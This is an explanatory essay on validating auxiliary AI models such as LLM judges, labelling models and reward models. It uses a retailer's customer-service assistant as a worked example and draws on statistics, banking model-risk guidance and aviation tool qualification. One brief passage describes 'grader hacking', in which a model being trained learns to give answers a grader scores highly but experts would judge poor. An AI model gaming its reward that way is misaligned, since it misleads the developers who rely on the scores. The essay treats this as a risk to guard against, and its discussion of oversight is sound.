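# Validation standards for LLM judges and other auxiliary models in AI evaluation and data labelling

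## What auxiliary models do and how one is tested

An auxiliary model is an AI model that scores, filters or labels another model's outputs or data and is not itself the product. Developers use auxiliary models mostly to save human labour. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, found that its best grading model matched a small group of non-experts in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

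The main model is the one a developer evaluates or trains with the help of an auxiliary model. A careful developer validates the main model by gathering evidence that it is fit for its purpose, both before release and while it is in use. The dispute is over how much of the same kind of evidence a developer should provide for the auxiliary model, since its verdicts often make up the evidence for the main model.

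### One assistant and its helpers

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service assistant built on a large language model (LLM). Before releasing a new version, the retailer tests it on 1,000 customer questions, such as "Can I return headphones I have opened?" Another language model, called the judge, receives each question with the assistant's answer, the retailer's policies and a marking scheme, and returns "pass" or "fail". The judge passes 930 answers. The retailer releases any version that scores 90% or more, so it releases this one.

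Nobody at the firm read the 1,000 answers. The firm turned the judge's verdicts into a percentage and based its release decision on that figure. The firm also gave its engineers the 70 failed answers as a list of things to fix, so the verdicts influenced their work.

Meanwhile the firm is preparing the version after this one, and wants to train it only on the good conversations from 50,000 old transcripts. A labelling model tags each transcript "resolved" or "unresolved", and the firm keeps the resolved ones. The tags are never reported as scores, but a transcript wrongly tagged "resolved" puts a bad conversation into the next assistant's training data.

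Researchers use labelling models too. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a study of which internal parts of a model retrieve information, used a language model to sort wrong answers into three kinds of failure. One author sorted 50 of the same cases without seeing the model's labels and agreed with it on 39. With so few cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%. The more relevant figure is their agreement on the one distinction the study's argument needed, which was 37 of 40.

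Some checks need no model. If the firm owes a customer a refund, a few lines of code, called a rule-based grader, can check whether the database records the refund. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar case in which code checks that the assistant verified the customer's identity and kept the refund within a limit, while a language model judges whether the reply showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. The engineers recommend code wherever it can do the job. But rule-based graders can also be wrong. One Anthropic model scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. After researchers fixed the grading and other faults in the set-up, the model scored 95%.

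A reward model produces scores that are used directly to train another model. The main model writes several answers to a question, the reward model scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the main model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The same software can serve as both a judge and a reward model. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a service the company is now retiring, describes graders that a developer can use either to score an evaluation or to supply the reward in fine-tuning. It also warns of "grader hacking", in which the model being trained learns to give answers that score well with the grader but badly with human experts.

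Graders also differ in how many answers they see at once. In single-answer (or pointwise) scoring, the judge sees one answer and marks it pass or fail, or gives it a number. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same question. The retailer might show its judge the old version's answer beside the new version's. Pairwise comparison suits a choice between two versions, but it can't measure how many customers got a wrong answer, because the better of two answers may still be wrong. Dev and colleagues note that researchers have studied pairwise comparison more than single-answer scoring, but focus on the latter because many open-ended tasks offer no second answer to compare.

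### Filling in the table

To test its judge, the retailer draws a random sample of, say, 200 of the 1,000 answers, so that it resembles what the judge actually grades. Experienced support staff mark these answers under the same marking scheme, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their marks are the reference labels against which the retailer checks the judge.

A judge's measured agreement with experts can depend heavily on how the reference label is defined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports agreement between judges and experts of 66% to 96% across 13 studies. One judge in the review matched at least one expert 83% of the time but matched the majority of the experts 51% of the time. Before anyone starts marking, the retailer should therefore decide what happens when two members of staff disagree.

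Each of the 200 answers now has two verdicts, and the firm can count the combinations. Suppose they come out like this:

| | Staff: correct | Staff: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 177 | 9 | 186 |
| **Judge: fail** | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| **Total** | 188 | 12 | 200 |

Agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the staff gave the same verdict. Here it is (177 + 3) / 200, or 90%. That is lower than the 94% a judge would have scored by passing every answer, since 188 of the 200 answers were correct.

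Two other numbers separate the judge's errors by kind. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, here 177 out of 188, or 94%. Specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails, here 3 out of 12, or 25%, so the judge passes three-quarters of the wrong answers. Of the 14 answers it rejected, the staff considered 11 correct, so most of the answers on the engineers' list of things to fix don't need fixing.

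The 25% is uncertain because it rests on 12 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 53%. The firm would like more wrong answers in its sample, but it can't tell which answers are wrong until somebody has marked them. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe the same difficulty in building sets of reference labels at Meta, where the rare cases include safety violations.

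### Taking out agreement by chance

Cohen's kappa is the usual attempt to put the judge's performance into one number that a lazy judge can't inflate. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge had assigned its 186 passes and 14 fails at random. The staff passed 94% of answers and the judge passed 93%, so both would pass an answer 0.94 × 0.93 = 87.4% of the time and both would fail it 0.06 × 0.07 = 0.4% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 87.8%. A perfect judge would exceed that by 12.2 percentage points, and this judge, which agreed with the staff on 90% of answers, exceeded it by 2.2. Kappa is 2.2 / 12.2, or 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

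Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces it to samples in which nearly everything falls into one category. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed two examiners' verdicts on whether 60 dogs had eyes healthy enough for breeding. For the left eyes, the examiners agreed on 53 of the 60 dogs (88%), but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

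Kappa can still be useful on lopsided data. The same two examiners judged the right eyes of 58 of the dogs, where "yes" was nearly as dominant, and kappa was 0.91. The difference came from how often they agreed on the rare failures. Of the eight left eyes that at least one examiner failed, both failed only one, compared with six of the seven such right eyes.

The retailer's kappa of 0.18 also has two causes, the lopsided sample and the judge's failure to spot wrong answers. A judge that gets 90% of correct answers and 90% of incorrect ones right would have a kappa of 0.80 on a sample split evenly between the two. On the retailer's sample, where 94% of answers are correct, the lopsided split alone would lower that judge's kappa to 0.47. The retailer's judge has the same 90% agreement, but its kappa is only 0.18 because it misses more of the wrong answers.

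Collot and colleagues think this dependence on the sample disqualifies kappa as a way of choosing judges. They also object that kappa measures consistency between two raters, when the firm wants accuracy against the truth. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, instead want a chance-corrected figure such as kappa to be the main number reported. For a pass-or-fail judge, Collot and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, at least where the reference labels are good enough to treat as the truth. Sensitivity and specificity don't change with the proportion of passing and failing answers, provided the answers are of a similar kind, and the firm can use them to see which mistakes to expect. Kappa is still useful as a warning, since anyone who saw a kappa of 0.18 beside the 90% would have kept investigating.

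### What the errors do to a decision

The retailer's judge passed 93% of the assistant's answers, when about 94% were good. The figures are close by luck, because the judge failed roughly as many good answers as it passed bad ones. If the assistant gets worse, these errors will no longer cancel out and the score will become less accurate.

Collot and colleagues show why with a short derivation. The judge's pass rate is the sensitivity times the share of correct answers, plus the rate at which it passes wrong answers times the share of wrong ones. Subtract the pass rates of two versions, and the measured difference between them equals the true difference multiplied by

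$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

This quantity is Youden's J, from medical testing. For the retailer's judge it is 0.94 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.19. Suppose the assistant got worse but the judge's error rates stayed the same. If the share of correct answers fell by ten points, from 94% to 84%, the judge's score would fall by about two points, from 93% to 91%, and the firm would still release the assistant. The score would not go below the 90% line until true accuracy dropped to 78%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the limiting case, in which the judge passes every answer and so every assistant scores 100%.

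A strict judge makes the opposite mistake and fails correct answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests how well models answer questions about statutes, reports that its judge rightly passed 61.2% of the answers, wrongly passed 0.9%, rightly failed 27.1% and wrongly failed 10.8%. The wrongful failures were often answers that were accurate but left something unspecified. The other figures in the judge's row below are calculated from these four.

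| Judge | Agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa | True pass rate | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's judge | 90% | 94% | 25% | 0.18 | 94% | 93% |
| A judge that passes everything | 94% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 94% | 100% |
| Judge in *Beyond Case Law* | 88% | 85% | 97% | 0.74 | 72% | 62% |

The legal judge has the lowest agreement of the three but is easily the best at telling good answers from bad, so a developer who wants to know which of two models is better should prefer it. However, the pass rate it gives is ten points too low, which would badly mislead a developer who wants to publish one model's pass rate uncorrected.

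The same conflict appears in the worked example that Collot and colleagues use to argue for J. Two judges checked 1,000 responses, 83 of which were safety violations. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69 false alarms. B has the higher plain accuracy (90% to 85%), but A has the higher J (0.61 to 0.49) and is the right choice for ranking models. For estimating the violation rate, B is much closer to the true 8.3%, at 11.6% against A's 19.6%. Whether a judge is accurate enough therefore depends on what its scores are used for.

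### A judge can be consistent and wrong

The test described so far compares the judge with people. An easier test runs the judge again on the same answers and checks whether its verdicts change. This measures reliability, but repetition cannot establish validity, which is whether the verdicts measure what they are meant to measure.

Suppose the retailer switches to pairwise comparison, and its judge always picks the first answer. Over three runs on the same 1,000 pairs, the judge gives identical verdicts, so its reliability is perfect. But whatever the quality of the answers, the new version wins all 1,000 comparisons if the retailer always puts its answer first, and roughly ties with the old version if the retailer shuffles the order.

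A judge can agree with itself almost perfectly and still favor answers in one position. Norman and colleagues ran judges repeatedly on the same pairs of answers and also swapped the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest self-agreement in the study, 0.992, but also the worst position bias, 0.192. The bias figure is the distance from an even split, so one position won about 69% of the time when each should have won half. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder position bias, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none.

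The researchers ran every judge at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, so high self-agreement is unsurprising. They cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at that setting, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of one. A judge does need to be reasonably reliable, since random verdicts can't be valid. But a firm that reports only repeatability still has to show that the verdicts are valid, which is harder. A simple check for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count how often the winner changes.

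### What "the same standard" can mean

People who say that an auxiliary model should meet the same standard as the main model may have any of three demands in mind.

They may mean the same process of review. Banks have the most experience of this, because they have long relied on models to price loans and measure risk. In its 2011 guidance on such models, the US Federal Reserve asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people with enough influence to make changes happen. Its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has since replaced that document. At the retailer, someone outside the team that built the judge would review its marking scheme and table of errors, and could stop the firm from using it.

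Another requirement is that the judge meet the same accuracy threshold as the assistant, so if the assistant must be right 90% of the time, the judge must be too. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives an example of fixed thresholds in practice. Of 54 judges, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, and 27 of those also earned the top rating when the researchers compared their kappa with the 0.801 that people reached with one another. A threshold is easy to enforce, but a judge can easily meet it for bad reasons. The retailer's judge meets a 90% agreement threshold while missing most of the wrong answers.

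The lightest demand is that evaluators keep the same records for an auxiliary model as for the main model. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), tells evaluators to keep the judge's logs as well as the main model's, along with model versions and scoring settings. It also tells them to check a judge against human verdicts on a representative sample, which goes beyond record-keeping because a firm could keep complete records of a judge without ever checking it.

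There are four competing positions on which of these demands, if any, a developer should accept. The first is that any model whose output helps decide what happens to another model should face the same validation as the model it serves, because its errors affect every result that depends on it. The second is that rigour should scale with materiality, or how much depends on the model, so a judge that clears releases needs far more scrutiny than one that sorts bug reports. The third, which draws on the statistics of Lee and colleagues and of *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), is that an imperfect judge is acceptable as long as the developer measures its error rates on a human-labelled sample and corrects the scores accordingly. The fourth is that a judge need only match human raters, and it draws support from an early finding that strong judges agree with people about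 as often as people agree with each other.

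## The case for holding every model to the same standard

The view that a judge should face the same validation as the model it grades comes mostly from people who manage model risk at banks. Model risk is the danger that a firm loses money or makes a bad decision because a model was wrong or because somebody misused it. The practice of managing it grew out of the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises US national banks.)

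Regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 with narrower guidance that excludes generative AI and so doesn't cover language-model judges. SR 11-7 was never formally binding, as Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out. But it sets out the reasoning most fully, and model risk managers still apply that reasoning to AI.

### What SR 11-7 asked for

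The regulators defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could be entirely qualitative, even expert opinion, as long as the output was quantitative. The uses they listed included measuring compliance with internal limits and maintaining a bank's "formal control apparatus", so the definition covered models used only to check something else.

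They expected banks to validate each model in three ways. Evaluating conceptual soundness means asking whether the design suits the purpose and whether evidence supports the design choices. Ongoing monitoring means checking after launch that the model still works and that people still use it as intended. Outcomes analysis means comparing the model's outputs with what happened, such as forecast loan defaults with real ones.

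Validators had to be capable of effective challenge, which the regulators broke down into the incentive to find faults, the competence to find them and the influence to get them fixed. One sign of influence was a record of models that the bank had changed after validation. Banks also kept an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired, with its purpose, its restrictions and the people responsible for it. The regulators thought it useful for each entry to list the model's underlying components, including any other models.

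### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to a judge, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A model is anything that turns data into estimates that inform a decision.
2. A judge turns answers into estimates that inform a decision about the main model.
3. An error in the judge passes into that decision.
4. So the judge needs the same review as the main model.

A firm can escape the definition in the first premise by calling its model something else. According to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, an editorial in the trade publication Risk.net, most banks skipped validation of Microsoft's Copilot assistant by classing it as a productivity tool. Scoring software is also easy to overlook. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) examines backtesting engines, which replay a trading strategy on past prices and report how well it would have done. SR 11-7's examples don't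 mention these engines. But the paper argues that an engine is itself a source of risk if swapping it for another changes a strategy's reported return relative to its risk. A backtesting engine scores a trading strategy roughly as an LLM judge scores an assistant, and anyone who relies on the score is exposed to its errors, whatever the firm calls the software.

The second premise depends on whether "pass" is a quantitative estimate. A single verdict looks more like an opinion, and the regulators' definition excludes qualitative approaches. But the retailer in the running example based its release on the pass rate, which is an estimate of the share of questions the assistant answers correctly. The judge and the counting together produced that estimate. SR 11-7 allows both to be treated as parts of one model, since it describes a model as having an input part, a processing part and a reporting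 part that turns estimates into business information.

The retailer's labelling model is a harder case because it only sorts transcripts for training, and nobody needs to calculate a number. Calling each tag an estimate with two possible values is a stretch. But even if the tags aren't estimates, the firm would still need to check them, because a footnote in the guidance says that qualitative approaches should also face "a rigorous control process".

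The third premise is too strong, because errors in the judge always affect the verdicts but don't always change the decision. The retailer would have released this version of its assistant even if it had known the true pass rate, though the same judge could have hidden a serious fall in quality. A more defensible premise is that the judge's errors can change the decision, and that the firm can't tell whether they have until it checks the judge. This is enough to justify validation, because the regulators defined model risk by the potential for harm.

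The case for giving the judge the same review as the assistant also rests on the assumption that as much depends on the judge. This seems right when the judge's score is the only evidence for a release, since a judge that passes bad answers will lead the firm to release a bad assistant. Even more may depend on the judge, because it will also grade later versions, and the regulators named broader use as something that increases model risk. If the firm also runs a trial with real customers before each release, less depends on the judge, and the argument supports reviewing it, but not necessarily to the same standard as the assistant.

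### Validating the retailer's judge

Suppose the retailer hands its judge to an independent reviewer.

The reviewer starts with conceptual soundness and asks why the firm chose this language model and this marking scheme, and what alternatives it tried. Some of the test questions might need only a rule-based grader that checks the return period quoted in an answer. The marking scheme has to specify how to grade awkward cases, such as an answer that gives the right return period for headphones but omits that the customer must pay the postage.

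The firm bought the language model from a vendor and can't inspect how it was trained. For such models, the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis, which means making small changes to the inputs and watching the outputs. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Italian firm Prometeia, lists 19 known weaknesses of judges that suggest what to change. The reviewer could pad a wrong answer with friendly filler, or have it cite a store policy that doesn't exist, and see whether the judge now passes it.

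The reviewer could also take 100 correct answers and change one fact in each, such as "30 days" to "60 days". This would give 100 answers that are certainly wrong, compared with only 12 in the random sample of 200. If the judge caught 25 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity on such errors would run from about 18% to 34%, much narrower than the earlier 9% to 53%. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones the assistant makes.

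Outcomes analysis here means comparing the judge's verdicts with the support staff's marks on the 200 answers. SR 11-7 also calls for setting limits for acceptable error beforehand and testing on data not used in development, so the 200 answers can't be ones the engineers used while adjusting the judge's instructions. A judge that catches only 3 of 12 wrong answers would fail any sensible limit. The regulators told banks to bar a model with significant deficiencies, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed.

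The comparison with banking is weakest here. A lender eventually finds out whether a borrower defaulted, but the retailer's "outcome" is mostly another opinion, its staff's. Complaints and repeat calls would be closer to real outcomes, though they exist only for answers that customers have received.

For ongoing monitoring, the reviewer would want a log of changes to the judge and a check that it always receives the current store policies. The regulators also told banks to track overrides, the cases in which people reject a model's output, because a high rate suggests that the model needs rework. At the error rates in the sample, the staff would overrule about 55 of the judge's 70 fail verdicts.

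However, overrides would never reveal the judge's worst fault, which is passing wrong answers. The regulators observed that users are less likely to challenge a result that favours them, and nobody on the assistant's team has a reason to dispute a pass. About 45 of the 930 passed answers are probably wrong. A random check of 60 passes would find around three of these errors, and the reviewer should insist on such a check for every release.

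### Who asks for this, and what banks do

FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, includes a control for language-model judges in its AI governance framework. The control requires firms to validate the judge against human experts, examine a table of its errors, and keep recalibrating it. People should review the outputs that the judge flags, those it reports low confidence in, and a random sample of passes. This covers most of what SR 11-7 would require, but the control doesn't call for a reviewer who is independent of the team that built the judge.

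Payzun and colleagues want a judge to be "a structured evaluator, not a source of truth". They ask for fixed versions, documented instructions and agreement checks between several judges. They would send strong disagreements to experts instead of averaging them away. In high-risk uses, they would also calibrate the judge against human-rated examples.

A stricter view would keep language-model judges out of much of this work. Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, doubt that a judge can meet a bank's standards of conceptual soundness, because it is opaque and may share the misconceptions of the model it grades. They prefer metrics based on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. These metrics can measure, for example, how closely each sentence of an answer matches a sentence in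 the source document.

They tie these metrics to human judgement in two stages. First, people label a set of answers, and the firm fits a curve that converts each machine score into the probability that a person would pass the answer. Then the firm takes a second labelled set and calculates, for each answer, one minus the probability that the curve gave to the person's actual verdict. For 90% confidence it finds the value $\hat q$ that about 90% of these numbers don't exceed. For a new answer $x$, it keeps every verdict $y$ that is probable enough:

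$$\{\,y : P(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \hat q\,\}$$

If $\hat q$ is 0.7, conformal prediction keeps each verdict whose probability is at least 0.3. For an answer with an 85% chance of passing, it keeps only "pass". For one with a 55% chance, it keeps both verdicts, which marks the answer as uncertain and suggests that a person should review it. The method ensures that the kept verdicts include the human one about 90% of the time, provided the new answers resemble the labelled ones.

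That promise would give the retailer less than it seems to. Its staff pass 94% of answers, so a useless metric that always returned "pass" would meet the 90% target. The firm would need to set a separate target for wrong answers. The embeddings come from neural networks, which are auxiliary models too. Sudjianto and colleagues can show which sentences matched, but explaining why the network placed them close together is harder.

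Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, is more favourable to LLM judges. Breeden, who heads the Model Risk Managers' International Association, thinks that the principles of SR 11-7 still apply to language models but that monitoring must take priority over validation before launch, because a model that passes every check one day may behave differently weeks later. Breeden does not trust people to do the monitoring unaided either, citing research on airport screeners and factory inspectors who miss more faults when faults are rare. Breeden therefore proposes that a second language model scan a sample of messages and send the questionable ones to a person. That person would not see the faulty messages that the second model failed to flag, so the proposal still needs something like the random check that FINOS recommends.

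Bankers disagree about whether foundation models can be validated. The Risk.net editorial quotes the head of AI at a large global bank: "You cannot validate a foundation model." Sharma, the model risk leader at Citi, argues in *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* that banks should class both the generative AI system and each application built on it as models, and validate them before deployment. Sharma concedes that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense. But the objection applies less to a judge than to Copilot, which can produce almost any text for almost any purpose. The retailer's judge does one task and has two possible outputs, so a validator can count its errors.

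Almost one-third of the 44 banks in a Risk.net study have partly automated their testing of generative AI, according to *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*. That figure covers all kinds of automation, not only LLM judges. Few of the banks let a judge approve models without human sign-off.

*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) points out that US regulators' guidance still covers a traditional credit model, while a bank has to work out its own controls for a language-model agent that helps to validate it. A supporter of equal standards would say that the agent needs the guidance more, since its mistakes could affect every credit model it reviews.

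### Who validates the validator?

If every model needs validation and the retailer validates its judge with a second language model, then the second model needs validation too, and so on without end.

The chain ends when people do the checking. The retailer's support staff marked the reference answers themselves, without relying on another model. The regulators ended their chain in a similar way in SR 11-7. A bank's internal auditors examined whether the validators were competent, objective and thorough, and reported to the board. The auditors were not supposed to repeat the validation, so their work didn't require another layer of validators.

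A second model can still help as a benchmark, to use the regulators' term. They wanted benchmark models to be rigorous, and warned that disagreement between the models doesn't prove the first one wrong and that agreement can be falsely reassuring. Two judges may well make the same mistakes. The retailer could use a second judge to find answers worth reading, but staff would still need to read them.

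Breeden offers another way to avoid this circularity. People write a list of specific statements that must be true of any compliant message, and the model checks each one instead of being asked whether the message is ethical. The retailer's staff might write "The answer gives the return period as 30 days." The model then no longer decides what counts as a good answer, but it can still misread the answer, and the firm can only learn how often by having people mark some of the same cases. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* goes further and keeps a version of the validation process with no language model in it, as a fallback and as a baseline for measuring what the AI adds.

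I think these replies succeed for the retailer, whose staff know the returns policy. They are much weaker where people can't reliably mark the answers.

### What equal treatment costs

Validation uses up some of the labour that a judge saves. If the retailer's staff marked all 1,000 answers for each release, they would mark 10,000 over ten releases. If they instead marked 200 answers once to validate the judge, then reviewed 70 fails and 60 passes for each release, they would mark 1,500. This saving depends on reusing the judge. For a single release, validation and review would take 330 markings, compared with 1,000 without the judge.

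A precise estimate is even harder to get because only 6% of the assistant's answers are wrong. Collecting 100 naturally wrong answers would mean marking about 1,700, more than the whole test contains. Planted errors take less work to collect, which is a good reason to use them even though they are artificial.

The number of reviews could also grow quickly. SR 11-7 told banks to list any variation of a model that warranted separate validation as a separate model, and one language model with 20 marking schemes could plausibly count as 20 judges. Risk.net's *Model Risk* benchmarking pages report that one very large US bank manages between 2,500 and 4,999 models. If each had one judge, the inventory would double. The same pages report that model risk teams are taking on more AI work with no increase in resources, and that banks already complain of excessive reviews of lower-risk models.

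Firms can spend less on validation without dropping judges from the inventory. iason's *Model Risk Management of GenAI Workflows* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a report by the Alan Turing Institute and others, recommends governing the whole workflow as one object with its components recorded, so a judge could share an entry with the assistant it serves. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* describes banks that now validate lower-tier models when something triggers a review rather than on a fixed schedule. Both measures save money by giving some models less separate attention than others, so they only partly meet the demand for equal treatment. Even before regulators withdrew SR 11-7, most of the 13 banks that Risk.net canvassed for its *Risk Management* coverage had gone further. Only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default, and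 the other 11 decided according to the level of risk.

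## The case for rigour in proportion to what depends on the model

US regulators have moved towards the approach most of those banks had already chosen. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a new letter, SR 26-2, which ties the rigour of validation to a model's materiality. People who favour this approach agree that a judge is a model and that its errors matter, but deny that every judge needs as much scrutiny as the product it grades.

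### Materiality in SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies define materiality by exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much a model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and a bank can sometimes measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose is a judgement about what the model is for. The agencies consider a model riskier if it helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. At the retailer, exposure would be something like the number of customers who use the assistant, and the judge's purpose would be to decide which versions of it reach them.

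Inherent risk comes from things like complexity, shaky assumptions and poor data, and is separate from how much depends on the model. A crude judge may therefore pose less risk than an accurate one if people rely on the crude one for little or use the accurate one for a job it doesn't suit.

A bank that considers a model immaterial may only need to identify it, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that could make it material. More material models warrant "more comprehensive and rigorous oversight". The agencies don't set the number of tiers or the boundaries between them.

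A bank that disagrees with SR 26-2 is under little pressure to follow it. The agencies wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against unsafe practices caused by poor model risk management. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", though the agencies still expect a bank's own governance practices to determine what controls such systems need. For auxiliary models, this exclusion conflicts with the principle that rigour should follow consequences. If a bank sorted transcripts with an older kind of text classifier, which calculates a probability for each label and generates no text, SR 26-2 would probably apply. It wouldn't apply if the bank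 used a large language model for the same job, even though a wrong label would do the same damage.

The agencies may still change it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's notice, still described the request as "planned". *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) argues that banks have to face the risks whether or not guidance arrives. In September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies.

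### The OCC's advice to its examiners

In November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), guidance that does cover generative AI, though the OCC wrote it for its own examiners. It is a framework for evaluating banks' use of "super intelligence", the US administration's name for all AI since September.

The main principle of the OCC's approach is that controls could become stricter as the potential harm from an AI agent's failure or misuse increases. The OCC suggests classifying a system by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. By the same reasoning, a ten-line script that releases any version scoring above 90% could deserve more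 scrutiny than an advanced judge that only suggests which answers an engineer should read.

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the factors a bank may weigh include the consequence of the decision, its reversibility, the effect on customers, and the system's autonomy and interdependencies. Interdependencies matter most for a judge, because it causes harm through the systems and people that rely on it. A decision may also be only partly reversible. For example, the retailer can restore the old version of its assistant in minutes, but it can't take back the wrong advice that customers have already followed.

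The OCC treats some established principles of model risk management as instructive and lets banks adapt them. According to Morrison Foerster, the scope, frequency and independence of the work may depend on the consequences of a use, how fast the system changes, whether its outputs vary between runs, and how much it relies on outside vendors. A typical LLM judge comes from a vendor who may update it at any time, and it may give different verdicts on the same answer. So even a judge whose use has modest consequences may need frequent checks, though each check can be small.

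Whether the framework covers models that score other models is open to interpretation. The OCC's examples of covered activities, which it doesn't present as a complete list, include customer service, operations and risk management. A language model that tests a bank's chatbot fits easily under risk management. But the examples are business activities rather than testing tools, so an examiner could reasonably review the chatbot without asking about the model that graded it.

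The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). It may still change what they do. Banks typically comply closely with guidance of this kind even though it isn't legally binding (Schroeder, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, 2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own risk tiers, which their umbrella group published in September (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

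Supervisors in other countries also scale their demands to risk, but they have been more willing to include AI in the same framework. Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks to tier models by materiality and complexity. Canada's banking supervisor includes AI in its Guideline E-23, scheduled to take effect in May 2027, which defines a model as something that processes input data to generate results. An LLM judge meets that definition more easily than the American one, which requires "quantitative estimates". In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that would have financial institutions rate each use of AI, including generative AI, by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it.

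### Tools that insert errors and tools that miss them

Aviation engineers have graded their helper tools for decades. Their current system comes from DO-330, which the US body RTCA published in 2011 to accompany DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software. A tool needs "qualification" only if it replaces or automates work and nobody checks its output. The required rigour depends on how bad a software failure would be and on what the tool could do wrong.

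The five levels run from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. If a tool generates code for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft, it needs TQL-1, which is about as demanding as the standard for the flight software itself. A testing tool for the same software that could only overlook an error needs TQL-5, which mainly requires the user to show that the tool does its stated job in the setting where they use it. If engineers also rely on the testing tool's results to justify dropping some other check, it needs TQL-4.

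The gap between TQL-1 and TQL-5 makes sense because a code generator can put a new defect into the aircraft, while a testing tool's mistake does harm only if the defect is already there and the other checks miss it too. The retailer's labelling model is like the code generator, since a wrong tag puts a bad conversation into the training data. The judge is like the testing tool, but it would move up a level if the firm used its pass rate to justify skipping a trial with real customers.

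Aviation's practice is evidence against equal treatment, since engineers in one of the most safety-conscious industries hold a checking tool to a much lower standard than the software it checks. But flight software goes through many layers of review and testing, while the retailer has one judge and no other check before release. Aviation's testing tools are also mostly conventional programs with written specifications, so engineers can establish fairly clearly whether a tool works. It is much harder to specify what an LLM judge should do with every answer it might receive. Developers should have something like aviation's other checks before they hold a judge to a similarly reduced standard.

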